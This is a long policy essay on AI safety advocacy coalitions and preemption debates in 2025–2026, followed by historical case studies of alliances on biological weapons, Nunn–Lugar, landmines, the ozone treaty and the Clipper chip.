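Opponents accused Humans First of being manufactured, but this does not seem to have made public concern matter less politically. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. After such a result, politicians have less reason to ask who paid for a protest. However, the question combined AI with data centres, so the result is little evidence of support for measures against catastrophe.

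### The reply from movement builders

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the companies' opposition to SB 1047 proves that moderation gains nothing. It says advocates should build enough public pressure to make a pause politically plausible. It also calls fears of a backlash overrated and predicts that even a clumsy campaign will do no real harm unless it turns violent or destructive.

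The post's model is the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, founded in 2026. Its members include two unions of about 1,000 people each, a university effective altruism group and the Pitt Democrats. Local organisers who already know these groups may seem less like agents of a distant foundation. But the coalition has no policy successes yet, and its membership leans left. SB 53 also weakens the claim that companies will defeat any useful law, although a sceptic could question how useful it is because it doesn't require audits.

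Transformer adds that expert advocates caused some of their own difficulties by working quietly for years, because lobbyists and populists filled the space they left. Persuading elites can also backfire. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, but Transformer says it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

Leicht has more faith in officials. He told ChinaTalk that good safety measures may need only technocratic support, and that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed senior figures such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But he admitted that luck played a large part, because frightened banks happened to contact the Treasury. He also thinks the resulting policy focuses too much on cyber attacks. Early access lets defenders repair software before attackers can exploit it, but nobody could stockpile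 vaccines against every pathogen a model might help design. Officials, like a popular movement, can therefore narrow the safety agenda.

### Separate organisations for separate camps

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht argues that safety organisations suffer for one another's mistakes because outsiders treat them as one group. The organisations have drawn on the same few funders and universities, and they usually take the same positions. Some took a risk by backing SB 1047, and Leicht says the bill's failure damaged most of the rest.

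He would divide the field by political camp. A Republican safety organisation could help write party platforms and supply people for government posts, which a bipartisan group cannot do. Another organisation could ally with the unions. If the Republicans lost an election or the labour alliance failed, only the organisation involved would suffer. Partisan groups could also raise money from partisan donors and so depend less on the usual safety funders.

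Leicht would also divide the work among separate organisations. Many safety organisations do research, present expert opinion, lobby legislators and address the public all at once, so a provocative public campaign can damage their researchers' reputation for neutrality. Separate organisations could also air genuine disagreements in public, which Leicht thinks would help convince outsiders that they were independent.

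The design depends on the differences being real. In an earlier essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht mocked the idea that advocates could rename AI safety "AI security" and present Republicans with the same proposals, because legislators would recognise the people and ask what had changed. One reader of *Unbundling* disagreed and argued that a small organisation could easily appear highly conservative while its staff kept their contacts on the other side. Experience counts against this view, since journalists reported who paid the Horizon fellows in Congress, and critics of Humans First learned within months of its loan from the Center for AI Safety.

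After its split from the left, Humans First resembled the kind of organisation Leicht had recommended. But an organisation that belongs to a political camp will adopt some of that camp's other positions. A conservative organisation may have to support visa restrictions to belong, even though a broad coalition would see this as agenda drift. Under Leicht's plan, other safety groups could limit the damage by saying openly that they disagreed.

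His favourite example of a narrow group is Encode, a youth organisation that campaigned against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. But Encode also sponsored SB 1047, in a coalition that included unions and actors. Narrow organisations may recruit supporters more credibly than a general AI safety movement, but they still have to work together to pass a law, and someone has to negotiate the terms.

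### Terms with the technology right

The "technology right" consists of the investors, executives and officials from the technology industry who support Trump. David Sacks, his AI adviser until March 2026, was its leading figure in the White House. Leicht argued in *The Devil You Know* (October 2025) that this faction was weaker than it looked because it gave Trump expertise, business contacts and money, but few voters. It therefore did best on subjects that voters ignored. Leicht expected that as AI began to affect jobs and children, the faction would face Republicans with far more voters behind them.

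Leicht thought this also explained why Sacks attacked safety advocates so often. No Republican faction would defend them, whereas an attack on parents' groups or on people worried about jobs would start a fight inside the party.

Leicht expected the faction's likely successors to govern AI worse, though safety advocates might welcome its fall. The successors would be populists who understood the technology poorly and might restrict sales of AI to friendly countries and obstruct its use at work. He took the administration's AI Action Plan as a sign that the technology right could take some risks seriously. He also saw an advantage in a divided Republican Party, because outsiders could play one side against the other.

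A week earlier, Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* had proposed a deal in which Congress would override a fairly broad set of state AI laws, as the industry wanted, and pass narrow but strong federal rules for frontier models. The proposal built on a draft law by Dean Ball, the analyst who had opposed SB 1047.

The case for a deal with industry rests on the weak position of a coalition's junior partners. When a bill is close to passing, negotiators cut clauses that nobody powerful will defend. Safety advocates might persuade a child-safety coalition to include a clause on testing frontier models, but parents' groups would probably not sacrifice the whole bill to keep it. Leicht therefore expected safety advocates to lose influence within their coalition as AI became more prominent, even while the coalition grew stronger. This was also his main criticism of the coalition's refusal to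 trade away state laws.

Later offers can be compared with his terms. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* presents Ball's draft, and *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) describes the administration's proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) covers the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced.

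| Proposal | What states would give up | What federal law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's draft, autumn 2025 | Some AI-specific rules, for three years | Permanent transparency duties for frontier developers |
| Leicht's terms, October 2025 | Rules on frontier safety and some other AI matters | Transparency, plus light pre-release testing or duties attached to whole companies |
| White House offer, June 2026 | AI laws in general | Online safety for children, age checks, protection against digital copies of people |
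| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Rules for developers that train models above 10^26 operations |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | The federal rules as a minimum |

The White House offer supports Leicht's fear that measures for children and artists would take the place of frontier safety. But it undermines another of his predictions, because the administration made the offer to supporters of those measures and so evidently did not think it needed a bargain with safety advocates. In the same month, LawAI, a research institute on AI law, called another draft bill the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

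Advocates who held out have so far seen the terms improve. Before the November election, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties in three areas, but Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand. The House's leading bill on state AI laws also still concerns frontier developers, although Leicht had expected other issues to displace that subject after the election. Leicht's strongest argument against holding out is in *The Night Before Preemption* (November 2025), where he warned that delay can stop a bad law without producing a good one. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no frontier safety law, and companies had spent another year releasing more capable models.

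### What the technology right did next

Leicht had asked both sides to stop attacking each other. In November 2025 Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a candidate for Congress, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models. Leicht wrote that this had damaged trust in the industry's willingness to compromise, and he regretted that each side would now spend much of its money cancelling out the other's.

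On 11 December Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order offered safety advocates nothing in return. Sacks helped to block the first testing order in May 2026, and in June he warned that overregulation could cause the United States to lose its six-to-nine-month lead over China (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026).

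Sacks held his position after the Democrats won Congress. On a podcast released on 7 November, he predicted a federal AI department that would have to approve frontier models, and said it would lead to a "surveillance and censorship state". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan account, quotes him at length. He was rejecting federal approval before release, one of the safety advocates' central demands and what they would want from a deal.

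Leicht's forecast about who would succeed Sacks was only partly right. Populists did not take over AI policy when Sacks left. After Mythos, Bessent and Trump's chief of staff became heavily involved. Leicht had mentioned in a footnote that a security scare might move the issue to defence and security officials, but he thought nobody could plan for it. The new arrangement was erratic, as he had feared. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning of the June order that shut down its frontier models, and Sacks defended the order.

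The Democrats who will run Congress from January also fit Leicht's forecast poorly. He expected populists to neglect frontier safety, but Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for an agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause. Leicht had warned against judging politicians by bills they were unlikely to pass, and the same caution applies to campaign promises.

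Supporters of broad alliances also object to how Leicht wanted advocates to pursue the deal. Negotiations would begin in private, and groups with commitments to allies could "voice mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight. A union that discovered this would have good reason never to work with those groups again. The advice is also hard to reconcile with his own warning against pretence.

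A more open deal might still be possible with other people in the industry. Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future* describes The Curve, a conference where people from every side of frontier AI policy repeatedly found common ground. But attendees may be unusually willing to compromise, and they cannot commit the White House or a super PAC to a deal.

### The argument from honesty and trust

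Some advocates distrust any alliance that requires them to lead with somebody else's concerns. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), who then worked at OpenAI, suggests why the safety community's strategies provoke resistance. He observed that the community tends to gather power. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments, recruits students and favours people who share its concerns when hiring and making grants. He did not accuse its members of selfishness, but argued that outsiders cannot check motives, so they look at who would gain power and often resist even when the arguments are good. As examples, he cited public criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI.

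Ngo expected this problem to grow as more people understood the value of controlling AI, because skilled political operators would join the contest. He recommended that advocates seek legitimacy by informing the public and designing safeguards against concentrated power. He also wanted them to care less about whether decision-makers already shared their fears and more about whether those people were competent. Above all, he wanted advocates to stop thinking that it was their job to guarantee a good outcome, because people who believe this are tempted to control others. He expected more people to become worried as AI improved and to join of their own accord.

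Ngo's argument also applies to unions and churches, though he did not discuss them. If safety advocates take up the cause of displaced workers only to gain the unions' support, they give outsiders another reason to doubt their motives.

Opponents of big-tent protests also have a practical reason for speaking plainly. They want the public to understand that AI abilities are rising steadily, that companies intend to build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to control it reliably, and why competing companies and countries cannot easily stop alone. Audiences tend to imagine a better chatbot, and talk about present harms may encourage that mistake. The measures these critics consider sufficient, such as a treaty with China to pause development, are so drastic that politicians would accept them only if they understood the danger.

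This argument assumes that milder measures achieve little. Someone who thinks that audits and incident reports would substantially reduce the risk can work with a union that knows nothing about superintelligence. Even supporters of a complete ban disagree about how much their allies need to understand. Some accept partners who just want companies to stop building such systems, as long as other people work on the technical problem.

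Borrowing other groups' arguments also exposes safety advocates to accusations of manipulation. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, though it disagrees with them, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. Safety groups have made themselves vulnerable to this charge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they had backed influencer videos and that their new populist allies did not necessarily share their gravest fears.

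However, choosing which true belief to mention first is not deception. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends opening with the principle that everyone should have a say in decisions that bind everyone. An advocate can sincerely hold that principle and also fear extinction. A fair test is whether they would still make the argument if it stopped winning support. Alexander McCoy, the organiser who wants to begin with jobs and surveillance, would pass if he cared about those issues for their own sake.

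Plain speaking also has drawbacks, as Sacks's reported jibe about "doomers" suggests. A later reviewer of Ngo's post doubted that a more cooperative manner would help much. The reviewer thought American politics would polarise any subject that became prominent enough, so advocates would have to choose between attention and consensus however they behaved.

Advocates in an alliance find it hardest to be honest when a partner says something false. ChinaTalk's host described the controversy over data centres' use of water as a "fake" concern, yet fears about data centres bring many people to protests. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* warns that blunt corrections sound condescending and lose more support than they are worth, though it considers correcting misconceptions part of an advocate's role. An advocate who says nothing may keep the partner, but gives critics a real example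 of the manipulation they allege.

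## Earlier alliances with military and security officials

Leicht and his critics draw mostly on a year or two of AI politics, too short a period to show which alliances last. Scientists and campaigners have worked with soldiers and defence officials to limit weapons, and some of those alliances are old enough to judge. One contributed to the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, another to the programme begun in 1991 to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and a third to the 1997 treaty against landmines.

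### Biological weapons and the decision of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had been developing for 25 years. The military would destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. Nixon also promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

The best-known outsider in the case is Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped to show how DNA copies itself and had advised the government's arms control agency. He had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). He appealed to American security when he spoke to officials, arguing that the United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from biological ones, but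 that a poor country could gain a great deal if American research showed how to make them cheaply.

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, faced hostile questions from members of Congress about chemical weapons, partly because nerve agent from an Army test site in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. Declassified papers in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Laird himself asked for a review of the chemical and biological programmes in the spring of 1969. He told his staff to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" because it lumped the two programmes together. Once officials treated them separately, they could give up biological weapons, which were less useful, and keep chemical ones. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which carried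 out Nixon's decision, begins by abolishing the combined term. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, still wanted to keep an offensive biological programme, so the scientists' partners at the Pentagon were its civilian leaders.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, connected the two sides. He knew Meselson from Harvard, and according to the Nixon Foundation, they met by chance at an airport. In July 1969 Meselson and the biochemist Paul Doty chaired a one-day conference of 29 scientists, lawyers and disarmament experts. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff attended, and that autumn he outlined for Kissinger the positions each agency would probably take.

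The president of the Salk Institute, which had co-sponsored the conference, summarised it in a letter to Kissinger (Slater, 1969). Participants thought that biological weapons added nothing to the American nuclear deterrent, but accepted that a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable while the Soviet Union had its own. James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that the United States give up biological weapons alone and reserve the right to answer a biological attack by other means, which was close to the policy Nixon adopted.

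It's hard to tell how much the scientists influenced the decision. Laird made his request months before the conference, and Kissinger replied to Slater in September that the government's study was already well under way. The National Security Archive points out that neither Kissinger nor Nixon mentions the decision in his memoirs. The best evidence that the outsiders mattered comes from notes of a telephone call on the evening of the announcement, held in the same archive as Slater's letter. In the call, Kissinger told Meselson that his paper had been useful and that it was good to show people inside and outside government working together. "We did it quietly which made it hard to mobilize objection," he added.

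Kissinger also wanted credit from liberals in return. He warned that his colleagues must not come to think that liberals would fault them for not going further every time they made a difficult move. Meselson sent Nixon a telegram of praise the next day, and Kissinger later gave the president a memorandum listing congratulations from eleven scholars and public figures. The praise was valuable to Nixon because many scientists opposed him over Vietnam. Some of the eleven still asked for a ban on using tear gas and herbicides in war, but the administration refused to accept one while American troops were using both.

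Meselson had a clearer influence on a smaller question. Officials disagreed about whether Nixon's statement covered toxins, the poisons that living things produce. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper recommending that the administration treat toxins as biological weapons, and Nixon did so in February. The Defense Department had already prepared a paper on the disagreement after *The New York Times* reported it, so Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* goes too far in crediting the decision to Meselson alone.

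Historians also disagree about how much the military was giving up. Nixon called the weapons' effects unpredictable, but *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the programme, describes an effort that had just begun to succeed. The weapons had low value mainly in comparison with other weapons. Infected soldiers take days to fall ill, which makes germs a poor battlefield weapon, and the United States had nuclear bombs for destroying cities.

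### A convention without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in August 1969, and Nixon supported its aims. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical weapons in the same treaty but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials could accept these terms because they had already decided to give up the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

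The Senate took much longer to agree than the White House. It approved neither the Geneva Protocol nor the convention during Nixon's first term, as the State Department notes. Senators and the administration disagreed over tear gas and herbicides, the dispute the 1969 conference had warned about. The United States ratified both treaties only in 1975.

By then the Soviet government was secretly expanding its own programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government consulted Meselson, who found their explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the team that traced the victims and showed that they had been downwind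 of the plant. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had existed.

The United States did not return to biological weapons even after it learned this, so the renunciation that officials and scientists had arranged in 1969 survived. In 2001, however, it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The renunciation had depended on the weapons having little value to the United States, and the Soviet military had judged their value differently.

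### Nunn–Lugar and the Soviet arsenal

In August 1991 Communist hardliners failed to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to break up. Nobody could be sure who would control its nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), 3,429 strategic warheads were outside Russia, mostly in Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

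Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, the Democrats who chaired the Senate and House Armed Services Committees, wanted to let the president spend up to $1 billion of the defence budget on Soviet relief and the conversion of arms factories. The timing was bad for a foreign aid proposal because the United States was coming out of a recession and a Democrat had just won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania after campaigning on domestic problems. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan in mid-November.

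The Carnegie Corporation of New York, under its president, David Hamburg, had already funded much of the work that revived the proposal, including a Harvard study of what might happen to the Soviet nuclear arsenal if the Soviet Union disintegrated. Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked in the Pentagon, co-wrote the study. Other foundations, including MacArthur and W. Alton Jones, also made relevant grants, according to *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Within days of the proposal's withdrawal, Hamburg brought Carter and William Perry, a former Pentagon official, together with Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who specialised in foreign policy.

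Nunn and Lugar then invited other senators to a breakfast where Carter presented the Harvard findings. The senators no longer had to defend aid to a former enemy, because the new proposal paid for destroying weapons that had been aimed at American cities. The Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8. NTI (2012), an organisation that Nunn co-founded, writes that the proposal's substance won over senators who disliked the politics. That is plausible, but the price may also have helped, since the new plan cost less than half as much as the old one.

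Congress attached the programme to a bill about giving surplus tanks to NATO allies, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The terms in the U.S. Congress' *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991) show how the sponsors protected themselves against the charge of generosity:

- The president could transfer up to $400 million from Pentagon accounts, but not from training or maintenance that the armed forces needed to be ready to fight.
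- The Defense Department would run the programme, using American technology and technicians where feasible.
- The president had to certify that each recipient was committed to six conditions, among them investing its own resources, letting the United States verify the destruction, and not using material from dismantled warheads in new ones.
- The president could ask recipients to repay the cost, for example in oil or minerals.

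This alliance had an unusual advantage because the same work served both the academics, who wanted to prevent accidents and theft, and the senators, who wanted fewer weapons pointing at the United States. The American military did not have to give up any of its own weapons, but early projects took funds from other defence activities until Congress gave the programme its own budget.

Work began slowly. In July 1992, *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found no shortage of money, but most of the $400 million had not yet been assigned to specific projects. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* later complained that the programme had achieved little and was paying for factory conversion and officers' housing. Those objections had some merit at the time. By May 2013, however, the programme had destroyed 926 intercontinental missiles, 498 missile silos, 155 bombers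 and 33 submarines, according to the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran it. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996.

The programme's most quoted figure is 7,616 warheads deactivated. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives this as 82 percent, which is the share of the programme's own target for 2018, but it is about 57 percent of the 13,300 warheads the programme started from. "Deactivated" means only that the warhead was taken off its missile or bomber, and Russia dismantled warheads without outside observers. Arms control treaties would have required many of these reductions anyway, but American money made them faster and safer, and probably made them possible in the newly independent states that could not afford the work.

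Cooperation with Russia lasted a little over two decades. The original agreement lapsed in 2013, and in December 2014, after seizing Crimea, Russia told American officials that it would end most of the remaining joint work. The missiles and submarines had been permanently destroyed, but Russia was free to build new ones. The programme continued in other countries for new purposes. DTRA reports that it has worked with more than 30 countries against biological threats and destroyed chemical agent from Libya and Syria.

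### The generals and the landmine treaty

Anti-personnel mines stay dangerous for decades after a war, and in the early 1990s they were killing or injuring thousands of civilians a year in countries such as Cambodia and Angola. Six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. One was the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, which could talk to soldiers in a way that human rights lawyers could not. Its leader, Bobby Muller, was a former Marine who had lost the use of his legs in the Vietnam War.

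On 3 April 1996 the foundation published an open letter to President Bill Clinton as a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times*. Fifteen retired officers signed it, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War; David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs; and James Hollingsworth, who had commanded American troops in South Korea. They argued that a ban would be humane and would not weaken American forces, because mines had often slowed or injured the army's own soldiers and modern forces had other ways to stop an enemy.

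The serving Joint Chiefs disagreed with the letter. They thought mines were essential to defending South Korea, whose capital was within reach of a large North Korean army, and other retired generals publicly supported them. In May 1996, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a worldwide ban but keep its mines in Korea and mines that destroy or disarm themselves after a set time. The letter had given campaigners a reply to anyone who called a ban naive, but it had not won over the officers who advised the president.

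Canada then took the negotiations outside the usual UN forum, where any government could block agreement, and invited every willing state to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. At the final talks in Oslo that September, American diplomats asked for an exception for Korea, more time to comply, and an exemption for the small mines that protect anti-tank mines from soldiers trying to remove them. The other governments refused to weaken the text, and Clinton announced that he would not sign. In December, 122 governments signed in Ottawa without the United States, Russia or China.

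The treaty forbids members to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, though they can request extensions for clearance. Members report their own progress. There is no permanent inspectorate, but members can vote to send a fact-finding mission. For a long time this worked fairly well. More than 160 countries joined and destroyed over 55 million stored mines, and even the United States hardly used such mines after 1991.

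Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led several of Russia's neighbours to reconsider their membership of the Mine Ban Treaty. Russian forces laid mines on a huge scale, and Ukraine also used them despite being a party to the treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing, and Finland followed. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice.

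| Country | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country at war remains bound until the conflict ends. It declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

Finland's army had never agreed with the American generals. The country has a border with Russia of about 1,300 kilometres and joined the treaty only in 2012, after which it destroyed around a million mines. Schwarzkopf and his colleagues had spoken for a force that usually fights abroad with control of the air. Their argument was much weaker for a small army that expects to defend its own territory against a larger army.

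### Four conditions for an alliance with the military

These cases differ in whether the military valued the weapon, whether anyone could check compliance, who paid, and whether a rival was expected to comply.

| Condition | Biological weapons | Nunn–Lugar | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet military | Washington wanted Soviet weapons gone and gave up none of its own | High in Korea and on Russia's borders, lower elsewhere |
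| Checking compliance | No inspections | American access to the destruction of missiles, silos and submarines, little to warheads | Members' own reports, with rare fact-finding missions |
| Who paid | The United States wrote off its own programme | Mainly the US defence budget | Members, with help from donor governments; armies lost a cheap defence |
| Rival's compliance | Hoped for, but American policy did not depend on it | Required, in return for money | Russia never joined |
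| How long it lasted | American renunciation still in force; Soviet Union cheated from the start | Russia took part until 2014 | Treaty still in force; five European members left in 2025–2026 |

A weapon's military value best explains whether countries kept their commitments to give it up. The United States kept its promise on biological weapons even after it learned that the Soviet Union had broken its own, while Finland and its neighbours left the landmine treaty without accusing any other member of cheating. But a rival can change a weapon's value. Mines looked obsolete in much of Europe in 1997 and useful again after 2022. Advocates who rely on officers' low opinion of a weapon therefore need to ask what would change that opinion.

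Verification had more effect on what these alliances achieved than on whether they survived. The biological weapons ban lasted without inspectors, but for two decades it did nothing to stop the Soviet programme, which Americans had most reason to fear. Under Nunn–Lugar, by contrast, American contractors could watch a submarine being cut up. Funding Nunn–Lugar from the defence budget gave the Pentagon a stake in its success, but also gave the programme's critics a chance to cut it every year.

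Three cases can't show that every condition is necessary, and nuclear arms control suggests that some can make up for others. American and Soviet commanders valued their missiles highly, but their governments agreed to limit them from 1972 and to reduce them from 1991. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and later by inspection, and expected the other to comply. Advocates who want limits on something that generals prize, as many now prize AI, would have to provide both a way to verify compliance and a reason to expect it. The scientists of 1969 and the retired generals of 1996 won their partners' support without needing either.

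## Earlier alliances with business and across party lines

The scientists who opposed biological weapons in 1969 had to persuade a president and his advisers but could largely ignore industry. Campaigners who want to restrict a commercial product face companies that can lobby, sue and move production abroad, so they may do better with some of those companies on their side. Environmental groups had DuPont's support for the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, and software firms joined civil-liberties groups against the Clinton administration's encryption policy in the 1990s. A third alliance, over climate change, failed in the Senate in 2010.

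### DuPont and the ozone treaty

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because they were cheap and not toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy large numbers of the ozone molecules that protect the ground from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It asked regulators to wait two or three years for that research, and warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans.

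*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont lost this first fight. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans. Other companies followed, and federal agencies moved to end nonessential uses. European governments rejected a ban, so European producers kept their spray-can business while American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. After that, DuPont had good reason to prefer limits that also bound its rivals.

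The pressure eased in the early 1980s. The National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. But environmental groups could still rely on the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977, which Congress had worded so that regulators had to act on ozone even while the science was uncertain. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* gives most of the credit for that wording to Radford Byerly, a congressional staff member. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to follow up its 1980 proposal to regulate CFCs more widely.

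British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Nobody yet knew whether CFCs had caused it, but by 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. That September, DuPont announced that it would support international limits.

Through a treaty, the State Department could offer DuPont limits on its European competitors, which a domestic law could not provide. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from the treaty. In the spring of 1987, other administration officials, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, tried to weaken the department's position. Hodel reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. Reagan sided with the negotiators. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed that September,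 required a 50 percent cut in production by the end of the century. Environmental groups and the EPA had wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years.

The prospect of selling substitutes explains much of DuPont's change. The company expected them to cost five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, which had earned it little since the 1970s. Few competitors had the engineering skill to make the new chemicals, so profit margins would be higher. Customers would not buy them while the cheaper CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Refrigerator makers had little reason to resist, since the coolant was a small part of their costs. Maxwell and Briscoe call this a coalition of "the green and the greedy", much like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers.

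The threat of regulation, rather than profit, explains the timing of DuPont's shift. Its scientists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, when its CFC business was already doing badly, but the company shelved the research once that threat faded. It changed course when the ozone hole made strict American rules look inevitable. Many companies in its position keep fighting, but DuPont's commercial interest then led it to support a treaty.

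DuPont credits science for its decision to phase out CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Earlier that month, DuPont had still maintained that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts, in a statement quoted by *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace case study. The panel's findings clearly mattered, but Maxwell and Briscoe are probably right that the 1988 decision only sped up a move to substitutes that managers had chosen in 1986.

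DuPont and the environmental groups never shared a programme, and each kept pressing for what it wanted. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Environmental groups persuaded Congress to tax some of the extra profit DuPont would have made from scarcity, and to limit HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less but still contain chlorine. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs. It fought the limits and lost, but did not turn against the treaty. By 1991 it was urging the EPA to phase out CFCs faster, which would also bring forward the market for its other substitutes.

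### Civil liberties, software and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that Americans encrypt their telephone calls with a chip called Clipper, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Each call had its own secret key. Before a conversation began, the chips exchanged a copy of this key, encrypted with a second key that the government held. Police with a warrant could use the second key to listen in. The computer scientist Matt Blaze describes the design in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

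Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, but opponents feared that the government would later forbid the alternatives. They also opposed existing export controls, which classed strong encryption as a munition and let American software firms sell only weak versions to most foreign customers. Some firms sold the weak version at home too, to avoid making two products.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed these policies, as did conservative groups such as Eagle Forum and Americans for Tax Reform. They all objected to government surveillance in general and did not need to agree on anything else. Microsoft and other software companies wanted foreign sales. In 1998, companies and advocacy groups formed Americans for Computer Privacy to lobby together. In the Senate, the Republican John Ashcroft, later George W. Bush's attorney general, worked with the Democrat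 Patrick Leahy.

Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, gave the opponents a technical argument in 1994. A Clipper chip used a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, to check that the block of data was genuine. A user could generate false blocks until one passed, which took well under an hour on average. The receiving chip would then work normally, but the police would recover a useless key. Criminals could therefore use the NSA's strong encryption without giving the government access.

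NIST (1994), the federal standards agency that had adopted the system, replied that the design still achieved its purpose and remained voluntary. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had evaluated Clipper for the government, agreed that the flaw did not undermine it. They had a point, because Blaze's method was too slow for most telephone calls and did not break the encryption. But the administration was asking the public to trust a secret design, and an outsider had found a mistake in it. Hardly anyone except the government bought the phones. Foreign customers had little reason to want a chip that American police could unlock, so Clipper might well have failed without his discovery.

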